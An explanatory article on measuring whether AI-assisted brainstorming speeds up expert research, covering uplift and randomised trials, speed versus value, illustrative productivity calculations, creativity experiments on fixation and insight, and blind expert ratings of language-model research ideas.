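# Does AI Brainstorming Speed Up Expert Researchers? How to Measure It

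## What it would mean for brainstorming to speed up research

AI-assisted brainstorming is the use of an AI model, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to produce or develop ideas. Researchers ask these models for hypotheses, experiments, objections and whole project proposals, and many say the help makes them faster. This is hard to verify because the benefit of a good idea appears months after the conversation that produced it. It is hardest to verify in fields such as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, where results come slowly and researchers often disagree about what a result is worth.

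Take a researcher who wants a better way to catch a language model concealing its mistakes. She spends an hour with an AI model, leaves with twelve ideas and feels that she has saved herself a week. Her impression is an example of felt inspiration, a researcher's own sense that a session with AI produced useful ideas or saved time. She may be right. But for her research to have sped up, four things would have to be true:

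1. Some of the twelve ideas are new, both to her and to the published literature.
2. The best of them are better than what she would have thought of in the same hour without the model.
3. At least one survives testing.
4. She reaches a useful result sooner than she otherwise would have, counting all the hours she spent, including those on ideas that failed.

AI brainstorming can fail to speed up research in several ways. The ideas may be new but bad, or good but no better than the researcher's own, or they may impress her colleagues and then fail in the first experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides AI research into generating ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, which then inform the next round of ideas. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop in computer systems research, where researchers whose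 solution shows no improvement go back to refine it or find another. A failed idea can therefore use up the time it takes to go through the whole loop, which is much longer than the minutes it took to think of the idea.

### Uplift and the missing comparison

Uplift is the difference between what a person produces with AI access and what the same person would have produced without it. Nobody can directly observe the latter, which is called the counterfactual. If a researcher spends an hour brainstorming with a model, we can't see what she would have come up with in that hour alone with a notebook.

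A researcher who wants to know whether AI sped up her work will use whatever comparison is at hand. She might compare this month with last month, though she was working on a different problem then. She might compare herself with a colleague who avoids AI, but that comparison is open to a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. If the most energetic researchers in a laboratory start using AI first, they will produce more than the others whether or not it helps. Selection also affects tasks, because she is most likely to open the chatbot for problems she expects it to be good at. Even careful studies have this problem. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that selection had worsened in a trial with software developers, mainly because the developers had come to expect more from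 AI.

The standard remedy is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. If a coin toss decides which of a hundred researchers get AI, the energetic ones should end up spread roughly evenly across the two groups. The control group, which works without AI, then stands in for the counterfactual. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such trials with language models. They call "uplift" a misnomer because some of the trials show no improvement. The term is best read as a quantity that can be zero or negative. Their interviews also turned up problems that drug trials seldom have. Members of the control group can use a chatbot on their own, and the model may change halfway through the study.

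The control condition also has to match the question. A researcher in 2026 probably uses AI to write code and search the literature, so a comparison with a control group that has no AI would measure the uplift from AI as a whole. To isolate brainstorming, the control group should keep AI for those tasks and give up only the conversations about ideas.

Blinding means keeping judges or participants from knowing which condition a piece of work came from. It is fairly easy to blind judges by removing names and typical chatbot phrasing from the proposals, but nearly impossible to blind the researcher, who knows whether she had a model to talk to. If she expects the AI to help, she may work harder on its ideas and report a better session afterwards, regardless of how good the ideas were.

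### Speed and value

"Faster" can mean two things. Speed uplift is how much faster a person finishes a given task with AI. Value uplift is how much more worthwhile work a person produces in the same time with AI, taking into account that they may choose different tasks.

A 2026 METR survey of technical workers illustrates the difference between speed uplift and value uplift with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The speed uplift is large because the dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but the value uplift is small because the dashboard isn't very important to her project. In the survey's numerical example, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The average speed uplift for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, and all of the apparent gain comes from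 a website that may hardly matter.

An earlier METR note on task substitution (2026) sets out precisely how time savings relate to the uplift in value. An engineer splits an 8-hour day equally between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. She still splits her time equally, so she now finishes four documents and eight code changes a day. The work she used to do in a day would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 33%. The work she does in a day now would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, as METR assumes for illustration, the uplift is 41%.

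When AI makes one task much faster, the gap between the measures widens. In METR's more extreme case, where code changes become five times faster, the three figures are 67%, 124% and 200%. The ordering depends on people choosing their tasks well and knowing how much AI helps them. METR warns that it could reverse if they don't.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people take on only because AI lets them do it with little effort. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives examples from colleagues, including building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and reworking a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Brainstorming can produce many Cadillac tasks, because an AI model asked for project ideas may well return some that are quick to carry out with AI but answer questions nobody needed answered.

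### The time saved on ideas

Two calculations show how brainstorming could matter. All the figures in them are illustrative.

The first concerns time. Let *p* be the share of a project that goes on finding ideas, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up that share. If everything else takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Say a project takes 400 hours, 40 of them on ideas, so that *p* is 10%. If AI doubles the speed of that part, the 40 hours become 20 and the project takes 380 hours, a speedup of about 5%. If the ideas came instantly, 360 hours would remain, so the speedup can never exceed about 11%. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies the formula to hardware design. If producing candidate designs takes 20% of the time, speeding up that stage by a factor of 20 speeds up the whole process by a factor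 of only 1.235.

The 10% figure matches one project recorded in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), in which framing the research took 8 of about 80 hours. That is a single case, and AI agents had already taken over much of the other work. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students in computer systems, who put 21.5% of their effort into designing algorithms. Algorithm design covers more than having the initial idea, so this figure is probably too high for brainstorming. Even if brainstorming did take 21.5% of the effort, doubling its speed would make research only 12% faster, and reducing its time to zero would make research 27% faster.

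The formula holds only if a researcher keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. She might instead explore more ideas when each takes less time. Kwa allows for this adjustment in an economic model estimating how a large increase in AI-written code affects research output. In the model, multiplying one input by some factor multiplies output by that factor raised to the power of the input's share of time. This puts no fixed ceiling on the gain, but with twice as many ideas and a 10% share, output grows by a factor of only 2 to the power 0.1, or about 7%.

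A larger correction comes from AI's effect on the rest of the project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) considers the opposite case, in which AI speeds up routine work but not insight. If insight takes 10% of the labour and must proceed one step at a time, research as a whole can become at most about ten times faster. As routine work takes less time, ideas take up a larger share of the project. If AI makes the other 360 hours of the example five times faster, cutting them to 72, the 40 hours on ideas become 36% of the project, and doubling their speed makes the whole project 22% faster instead of 5%. This shift may already be under way, since Anthropic said in April 2026, in a statement Kwa quotes, that its own acceleration was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

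### The choice of project

The second calculation keeps the time per project the same and raises the success rate. Suppose one project in ten succeeds, and talking to an AI model helps the researcher choose better projects, raising the rate to 15%. The average number of projects she needs for each success is one divided by the success rate, so it falls from 10 to 6.7. At 400 hours per project, each success takes her 2,667 hours instead of 4,000, which makes her 1.5 times as productive.

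The size of this gain depends on how long she spends on projects that fail. If she can recognise a bad project after 100 hours and drop it, each success takes 1,300 hours at the lower rate (one full project and nine abandoned ones) and about 967 at the higher. The gain shrinks to 1.34 times, because quitting early already saves some of the time that better ideas would save, but it is still several times the gain from faster ideation.

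A success must also be worth the same in both cases. An AI model could raise her success rate by steering her towards safe projects, but if those were worth two-thirds as much on average, the whole gain would vanish. Fluent, plausible proposals could also slow her research. If they lowered her success rate from 10% to 8%, the number of projects per success would rise from 10 to 12.5, even if she enjoyed every brainstorming session.

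### The cost of sorting

An AI model can list fifty ideas in about a minute, but someone then has to read them. At ten minutes each, that takes more than eight hours.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, collected experienced researchers' judgments of AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Each researcher had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them with a partner, or about ten minutes per proposal. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, but only for judgments in which the rater reported strong confidence. A researcher who skims fifty ideas alone may therefore not find the best one.

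People under pressure may skip the sorting. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave twelve Microsoft researchers 100 minutes and a set of AI tools to produce an empirical paper. All three teams said output arrived faster than they could evaluate it. Observers logged 33 exchanges with AI. The teams accepted one outright and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. The observers may have missed some decisions because they were overloaded. There was also no comparison group, so the deadline may have caused the haste as much as the AI did.

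Testing ideas limits the researcher more than reading them does. Wang points out that candidates that are easy to generate can overwhelm checks that take a lot of work, unless somebody controls how many go forward. If the researcher has 10 hours a week for pilot experiments and each takes 5 hours, she can try two ideas a week. If the model offers her twelve ideas, or fifty, the extra ones help only if she can tell which two to try.

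Charging the eight hours of sorting to each 400-hour project gives the following picture, on the simple assumption that failures run their full length.

| Illustrative case | Hours per project | Success rate | Hours per success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI brainstorming | 400 | 10% | 4,000 | none |
| Ideas found twice as fast | 380 | 10% | 3,800 | 1.05× |
| The same, plus sorting 50 ideas | 388 | 10% | 3,883 | 1.03× |
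| Better choice of project | 400 | 15% | 2,667 | 1.50× |
| The same, plus sorting 50 ideas | 408 | 15% | 2,722 | 1.47× |

Sorting through the ideas takes eight hours, which is about two-fifths of the time that faster ideation saved but small compared with the gain from choosing better. A rise in the success rate from 10% to 10.2% would make up for those hours. In a one-week project, however, eight hours would be a large share of the time, and a long list of ideas could easily slow the researcher down.

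If brainstorming with AI speeds up research, it probably does so mainly by changing which projects people take on, and timing the work would miss most of that effect. A researcher could hardly detect the change from her own record either. If her success rate rose from 10% to 15%, she would expect 1.5 successes in ten projects instead of one, and her chance of having none would fall from 35% to 20%.

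## Creativity experiments on prompts, examples and the feeling of insight

An experiment can show within minutes whether an outside prompt changes the ideas a researcher writes down, whereas it takes years to find out whether her success rate has risen. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s, mostly using other people's ideas as the prompt. They compare people who received a prompt with people who did not. A researcher judging her own sessions can't make this comparison, because she doesn't know what she would have written without the prompt. Some experiments also asked participants whether the prompt had helped, so their sense of being inspired can be checked against what they produced.

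### Group brainstorming

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this a year later by having some participants brainstorm for 12 minutes in groups of four and others alone. They then pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once. These pooled sets, known as nominal groups, held nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups produced. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the four ties all came from groups of two.

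Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find the cause. In the first, 48 schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Real groups of four averaged 32 ideas when the boys expected to be assessed individually and 24 when they expected only the group's total to count. Nominal groups averaged 84 and 65 respectively. Free riding, or leaving the work to others, therefore explained little of the gap. The average quality of the ideas was about the same in all conditions, so the nominal groups also had more good ideas (13 against 3 under individual assessment). Each condition had only three groups, but the difference was very large.

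Fear of being judged explained little of the gap either. Students working alone produced fewer ideas when they thought judges or classmates would evaluate them, but when Diehl and Stroebe added the same threat to both group and individual sessions, most of the gap remained.

The fourth experiment tested turn-taking by asking 60 psychology students to think of ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights and could speak only when nobody else was speaking. Four such students together produced 38 ideas if they could hear one another and 46 if they could not. Students who had the same lights but were told to ignore them produced 103, close to the 106 from students working alone. Real groups produced 56. Most of the loss came from having to wait for a turn, which is called production blocking. Talk filled only 73% of the session, so the groups were not short of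 time. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory and can't develop new ones while they wait to speak.

A researcher using a chatbot can still write down an idea the moment she has it, so this loss need not occur. Electronic brainstorming, in which group members type ideas into linked computers at the same time, is a closer parallel. According to *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, its benefits for small groups are an illusion, but large groups do better with it than the same number of people working separately.

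The nominal group is also a useful template for testing AI. An experiment could compare researchers who talk to a model for an hour with researchers who work alone for an hour and then add a list of ideas the model produced without their input. If the two sets of ideas were equally good, the conversation would have contributed nothing.

Members of brainstorming groups tend not to notice the loss. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Paulus and colleagues reported that people who brainstorm in groups still think they have done better, a belief now called the illusion of group productivity. The British Psychological Society describes an explanation from Bernard Nijstad and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. Someone working alone notices every moment when no idea comes, while in a group other people's talk fills those moments. Nijstad's team asked hundreds of students, alone or in groups, to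 suggest ways to attract tourists to Utrecht. The students in groups were more satisfied with their performance and felt they had got stuck less often. Group members may also mistake other people's ideas for their own.

Both explanations could apply to chatbots. Because a chatbot always has another suggestion ready, a researcher using one may never experience the silences in which she would notice she is stuck, and a week later she may not remember which ideas were hers. The illusion can also mislead people who study brainstorming. *Electronic Brainstorming*, a critical review of the computer-based method, warns that researchers may overestimate its benefits when they measure performance by asking participants how well they did.

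### Fixation on examples

Fixation is the tendency to stay close to an example one has just seen. Jansson and Smith first documented it among designers in 1991. The later paper *Design fixation* describes how they asked engineering students and practising mechanical engineers to produce as many designs as possible for a bike rack and for a device to help blind people measure ingredients. Some participants received a drawing of one solution, supposedly to show the format their answers should take. Both the students and the professionals who saw the drawing tended to repeat its features, including ones that violated the instructions.

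*A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people who teach design fixate on an example they are shown. At a workshop, 31 participants, mostly engineering design faculty, had 45 minutes to design a machine for shelling peanuts in places without electricity. Nine received only the problem. Another twelve also saw an example, a petrol-powered press that was costly to build, hard to control and unable to separate the nuts from the shells. The remaining ten saw the press along with material meant to counteract fixation, including analogies and a list of possible energy sources.

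The twelve participants who saw only the example press had fewer ideas than those who saw no example, reused more of the press's features and proposed more petrol engines. The additional material reduced copying from the press. Yet the twelve tended to say that the press had helped them. Linsey and colleagues conclude that participants' opinions are not an accurate way to evaluate a design method.

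Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing felt inspiration in experts. The participants knew the subject and thought well of the example, even though it reduced their output. However, the groups were small, and the experiment counted ideas without judging their quality, so someone who produced fewer ideas may still have produced the best one.

Examples can improve ideas. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but the ideas were more novel. Ideas that copied more from the examples also tended to be of higher quality. Sio and colleagues suggest that an example leads people to search one area more deeply instead of moving between areas. The benefits were greatest with a single, uncommon example. Linsey and colleagues had deliberately chosen a flawed example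 built from common solutions, which helps explain why their result was much worse.

For AI brainstorming, this suggests that one odd proposal may help a researcher more than a list of fifty familiar ones. It also means that a model's first suggestion matters a lot, because if it's poor, she may spend the rest of the hour on variations of it.

### Distance and timing

An analogy is near if it comes from the same kind of problem and far if it comes from a different one. *On the Benefits and Pitfalls of Analogies for Innovative Design* (Chan, Fu and colleagues, 2011) compared the two in an experiment with 153 students, most of them in the final years of an engineering degree. The students had to design a cheap, portable device that collects energy from human movement. They worked for 10 minutes without examples, spent 10 minutes with two patents and then had a final 10 minutes for more ideas.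 A control group received no patents. The near patents were for generating electricity, for instance with a water wheel. The far ones included the escapement of a pendulum clock and a floor that protects a building's contents from earthquakes.

Chan and colleagues measured novelty by how rare a solution had been in the first 10 minutes, before anyone saw a patent. If *T* is the number of solutions to some part of the problem in that phase, and *C* is the number of the same type as the one being scored, then

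novelty = (*T* − *C*) / *T*

A solution type that made up 5 of the first 100 would score 0.95, and one that nobody had thought of would score 1.

Students who saw far patents had more novel ideas than students who saw near ones. The difference was a moderate 0.56 standard deviations. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, who saw no patents. Without that control group, researchers could easily have concluded that far analogies make people more creative, when part of the gap might have come from near analogies making them less so. Only students who saw patents that were both far and unfamiliar, such as the earthquake floor, had more novel ideas than the control group. Students who saw familiar patents had fewer ideas than the control group and explored a narrower range of solutions.

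Far patents also made the quality of a student's ideas vary more. This could help a researcher, who needs only one excellent idea and can discard the rest, but in this experiment the students' best ideas were no better. A researcher would also have to recognise the best idea to benefit from it.

Other experiments have found no advantage for far analogies, so the evidence that they help is mixed. Still, asking a model how a clockmaker or a seismologist would approach the problem may be more productive than asking for the ten most promising approaches, which the researcher probably already knows.

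The timing of an example may matter too. Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*, asked online workers to spend 15 minutes inventing products that use a fabric able to display video. One group saw no examples. The other three groups saw examples in sets of three, one group every three minutes, one after 30 seconds without typing, and one on request.

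| When examples appeared | Participants analysed | Average number of ideas | Average novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 | 10.9 | −0.18 |
| Every three minutes | 25 | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| After 30 idle seconds | 28 | 13.8 | −0.01 |
| On request | 19 | 10.9 | 0.18 |

Other online workers rated the novelty of the ideas, with zero as the average score. The number of ideas differed statistically significantly only between the idle group and the three-minute group. Examples on request led to ideas that were rated as more novel than those produced with no examples or with examples after idle time. Usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

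The request condition resembles how a researcher uses a chatbot, since 15 of the 19 participants said they had asked for examples when they ran out of ideas. But the comparison has a selection effect, because Siangliulue and colleagues excluded 7 of the 26 people in that group for asking for examples once or not at all. The remaining 19 may have been more engaged than people in the other groups, where nobody had to ask for examples. Siangliulue and colleagues also suggest another explanation for the idle group's result. When new examples appeared, participants may have realised that the system was monitoring them and gone back to work. A placebo prompt, which looks like help but has no content specific to the problem, could separate the effect of feeling monitored from the effect of the examples.

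### The feeling of insight

Researchers often judge a brainstorming session by whether they had a feeling of insight. On puzzles, Salvi and colleagues found in 2016 that solutions reached by sudden insight were more likely to be correct than solutions reached step by step. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* reports that this held for word associations, anagrams, picture puzzles and fragmented drawings. Salvi and colleagues' explanation is that an insight arrives complete or not at all, while someone reasoning step by step can run out of time and guess.

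*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports the same pattern in more than 400 people, using three types of word puzzle in which the answer has to fit several clues. On one type, 63% of answers reached by insight were correct, compared with 38% of those reached by analysis. On the other two, the figures were 38% versus 19%, and 63% versus 34%.

On the first type of puzzle, the odds of being correct were 2.9 times higher for solutions that came with a feeling of insight. Suppose, for illustration, that research ideas without that feeling succeed one time in ten. If the same odds ratio applied, ideas with it would succeed about one time in four. A researcher should then test those ideas first, although three-quarters of them would still fail.

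The ratio may not carry over. *The Aha! Glow* distinguishes puzzles with a single correct answer from open-ended tasks with many possible answers of varying merit. Someone solving a puzzle may be able to unconsciously check an answer against what she already knows. A researcher with a new idea for detecting deception in a language model has nothing comparable to check it against, because nobody knows yet whether it works. The paper also cites evidence that people overestimate how much creative work comes from sudden insight and underestimate how much comes from sustained effort.

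Experimenters can also induce a feeling of insight. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, had 300 people judge whether statements were true while solving accompanying anagrams. People who solved an anagram rated its statement as truer, even when it was false. The effect was especially strong when they reported an "aha" moment. They seem to have treated their satisfaction at solving the anagram as evidence for the statement, though solving it gave them none.

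The same team repeated the result with a larger sample of 3,000 participants in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022). Participants again rated claims such as "people's core qualities are fixed" as truer when an anagram had produced an "aha" moment. A second experiment, with 1,564 participants, found that the effect occurred only when the claim and the insight came at the same time. An AI model's answer can contain a clever reframing and an unsupported prediction in the same paragraph, so a researcher pleased by the first might be too quick to accept the second.

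Wrong answers can also produce a feeling of insight. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, participants first encountered words on a common theme, then solved anagrams that looked like words from that theme but had other solutions. Many gave the wrong word and reported an "aha" moment. These false insights felt weaker than true ones, so the strength of the feeling may still help a person judge whether an answer is right. A long conversation with a model about one mechanism could similarly prime a researcher to see that mechanism in whatever problem she looks at next, although no experiment described here has tested this.

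### Exposure to AI ideas

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) added AI ideas to this type of experiment. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries each proposed creative uses for objects such as a tyre, a shoe or a bottle. Before answering, they saw examples, of which none, a few or many came from ChatGPT. The rest were answers from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas could pass from one participant to the next. Some participants saw labels showing which ideas came from AI.

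Seeing AI ideas did not make people's own ideas more original. But when people saw many AI examples, their ideas differed more from one another, and this diversity grew faster along the chain. Labelling the AI ideas made no overall difference. Participants seemed more likely to adopt labelled AI ideas for the harder objects, though Ashkinaze and colleagues call this finding speculative because the experiment used only five objects.

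A language model trained on human ratings scored the originality of each answer. Its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.81, but they did not measure whether the idea would work. Participants could read the AI's ideas but could not ask for others or challenge them. The examples came from ChatGPT-3.5, the free model at the time, which is far weaker than the models researchers use in 2026. The study is therefore better evidence about reading a list of AI suggestions than about an hour's conversation with a current model.

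In 2024 Doshi and Hauser reported nearly the opposite pattern. They asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to one another than the unaided stories were.

The studies used different tasks and models, but their different comparison groups may explain much of the disagreement about diversity. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers worked from their own imaginations, which differ from person to person. Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group read one another's answers, which can make ideas converge, while the AI examples came from outside the group. AI may therefore reduce diversity among people who would otherwise have worked separately and increase it among people who already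 copy each other. Researchers in a small field who read the same papers and attend the same workshops could belong to either group.

Lost diversity matters because AI can help each researcher while hurting the field. Suppose ten researchers each pursue a different idea with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If AI raises each idea's chance to 15% but leaves the ten researchers working on only four different ideas, the chance that at least one idea succeeds falls to 48%. They would need at least seven different ideas to do better than before. Yet every researcher could correctly report that AI had improved her chance of success. AI-written scientific hypotheses may cluster in a similar way.

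### Experts and longer projects

Most participants in these experiments were students, online workers or volunteers. Fixation has the most evidence from experts, since both Jansson and Smith's engineers and Linsey's design faculty copied flawed examples. Paulus, Ortega and Larey (1995), in *Performance and Perceptions of Brainstormers in an Organizational Setting*, tested group brainstorming at a corporation, where employees trained in teamwork brainstormed about an issue at work, both in groups of four and alone. The results were consistent with earlier laboratory research.

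The evidence on distance and timing is weaker in this respect. Chan's participants knew some engineering but were students, and Siangliulue's task needed no expertise. Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited some of their volunteers through a newsletter for creative professionals, but the task was to think of uses for a tyre, which was not part of their professional work. The insight experiments used puzzles and general statements, not claims from a field the participants had studied.

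Expertise could change the results in either direction. Linsey and colleagues cite research suggesting that designers fixate more when an example draws on principles from their own discipline. If so, a researcher would be more likely to fixate on an AI suggestion from her own specialty than on one from elsewhere. They also cite a study in which experts used more analogies than novices, and experts are better at drawing general principles from them. An experienced researcher might therefore get more from a distant analogy than Chan's students did.

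Short sessions are another problem. Chan's students each produced about one fewer idea when they read far patents, which matters in a half-hour session but would be trivial in a six-month project. Fixation could do more harm in a long project if a researcher builds months of work on the first plausible suggestion, or it could wear off as colleagues object and experiments fail. According to the University of Cambridge's *Thinking inside the box*, little is known about how fixation occurs in professional projects with conflicting objectives, long timescales and experienced teams. One of the university's researchers interviewed designers at innovation consultancies, who said they guarded against fixation best by reflecting on earlier occasions when they had become fixated. A researcher can do that only if she eventually finds out which of her ideas misled her.

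## Blind expert ratings of AI research ideas

The quickest way to judge an AI model's research ideas is to have experts rate them. An idea rating is a score experts give a written research idea before anyone has tried it. An expert can rate an idea in half an hour, whereas carrying it out can take months, so a rating study can cover many ideas and compare AI with people directly. The organisers can also hide the source of each idea from the experts.

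### A language model against 49 researchers

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first head-to-head comparison of research ideas from a language model and from experts. The experts worked in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, because such projects need little computing power and other researchers could later carry them out.

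The human ideas came from 49 researchers at 26 institutions, most of them doctoral students. Each chose one of seven topics (bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics or uncertainty) and had ten days to write a proposal, spending five and a half hours on it on average. They earned $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best-rated ideas.

A program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the AI ideas. For each topic, it retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and discarded near-duplicates, which left about 200. It expanded these into full proposals and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposals formed the second condition. For the third, Si picked proposals from the same pool by hand, to estimate how good the AI ideas could look if a better judge selected them. Each AI condition had 49 proposals, and 17 appeared in both.

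Si and colleagues then tried to ensure that reviewers compared only the ideas. They matched every human proposal with an AI proposal on the same topic, so neither side could score higher by choosing more fashionable problems. All the proposals followed one template. A language model rewrote them in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human proposals had lost no content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right half the time. Reviewers may still have been able to use length as a clue, since the AI proposals averaged about 1,190 words and the human ones about 900.

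79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which condition an idea came from. Some of them had also written proposals, but nobody reviewed their own. Each idea received two to four reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the program | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
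| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, by 0.80 points for those the program chose and 0.97 points for those Si chose. Si and colleagues used three statistical tests to check whether chance could explain these differences.

The first test treats every review as a separate observation and divides the gap between two averages by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. For the program's choices, the standard error is about 0.23 points. The gap is more than three times that size, which would rarely happen by chance. Si and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are several.

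But reviews of the same idea are not fully independent, because a good idea tends to get high scores from everyone. The second test therefore averages the reviews of each idea and compares 49 ideas with 49 ideas. The gap becomes 0.76 points, with a standard error of about 0.27, and remains statistically significant. Some reviewers are also more generous than others, so the third test uses only the difference between each reviewer's scores for the two kinds of idea. The 70 reviewers who had read both human ideas and AI ideas chosen by the program scored the AI ideas 0.94 points higher for novelty on average.

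The novelty result is therefore solid, but the difference is modest. Based on the second test, and assuming scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI idea would be rated more novel than a randomly chosen human idea about two times in three.

The feasibility result is much less certain. The AI ideas scored slightly lower, but the difference was not significant in any of the tests. The second test's figures are consistent with AI ideas being anywhere from 0.8 points less feasible to 0.3 points more feasible. The reviewers' comments suggest a real weakness. They complained that AI proposals were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or needed too many resources. For example, one proposal required further training of a model with 176 billion parameters. The reviewers found the human proposals less innovative but better grounded in existing work.

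The human and AI ideas were also not comparable samples. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, near the middle. The AI ideas were the best of thousands. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the experiment compares two ways of generating and selecting ideas. An idea thought up on the spot is a reasonable stand-in for what a researcher would come up with in an afternoon, but a poor one for the idea she would choose to spend a year on.

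### What scientists would pursue

Si's reviewers judged projects for somebody else, whereas Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists about ideas for their own research. They invited researchers who had together written 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and 6,749 took part. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

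For each preprint, a language model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background but left out the authors' hypotheses. Bao and colleagues then had 26 models propose hypotheses. Each preprint author rated five of these on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and also rated their own willingness to pursue them.

In Bao and colleagues' statistical model of willingness to pursue an idea, the probability of the idea being true mattered most, with a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The overall scores from Si's reviewers, by contrast, correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The studies covered different fields and asked different questions, but the difference makes sense because a scientist who pursues a daring idea that fails could lose a year, while a reviewer who praises it loses nothing. The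 highest-rated ideas may therefore not be the ones researchers adopt.

Authors were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. This makes uplift harder to estimate, because the AI suggestions a researcher is most likely to pursue are also the ones she would most likely have thought of without AI.

Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. Bao and colleagues had told all participants that the hypotheses came from AI, so this reluctance may partly be a reaction to the source. Without blinding, the ratings also can't show how the AI hypotheses would compare with human ones.

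Bao and colleagues compared the content of the two sets of hypotheses. They looked for substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them far less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. This may be because journals favour positive findings, so the models' training data contains few null results. A researcher who asks a model why her method works may get many mechanisms but no suggestion that it doesn't work.

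The models did better on variety. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses about as diverse as the human authors', while models without a reasoning stage tended to propose similar hypotheses. The earlier finding that 4,000 AI ideas contained only 200 distinct ones came from a model without a reasoning stage, so current models may be less repetitive than it suggests.

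### How much a score can move by chance

A score is of little use if the same person would rate the same idea very differently a month later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each researcher rated six AI ideas and one human idea taken from a recent paper in their field. They rated a second set of seven ideas, typically about three weeks later, without knowing that it would include the same human idea.

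The reliability of the overall score was 0.59, where 1 means the two scores always matched and 0 means the first gave no information about the second. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a measurement error of 1.585 points on the 0-to-10 scale. This is roughly how far a single score typically lies from the average the same person would give if they rated the idea afresh many times.

When a researcher rates an idea twice, both scores contain this error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference between the two scores has a typical error of √2 × 1.585, or about 2.24 points. Chance alone keeps 95% of such differences within 1.96 times that amount:

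smallest change that counts = 1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

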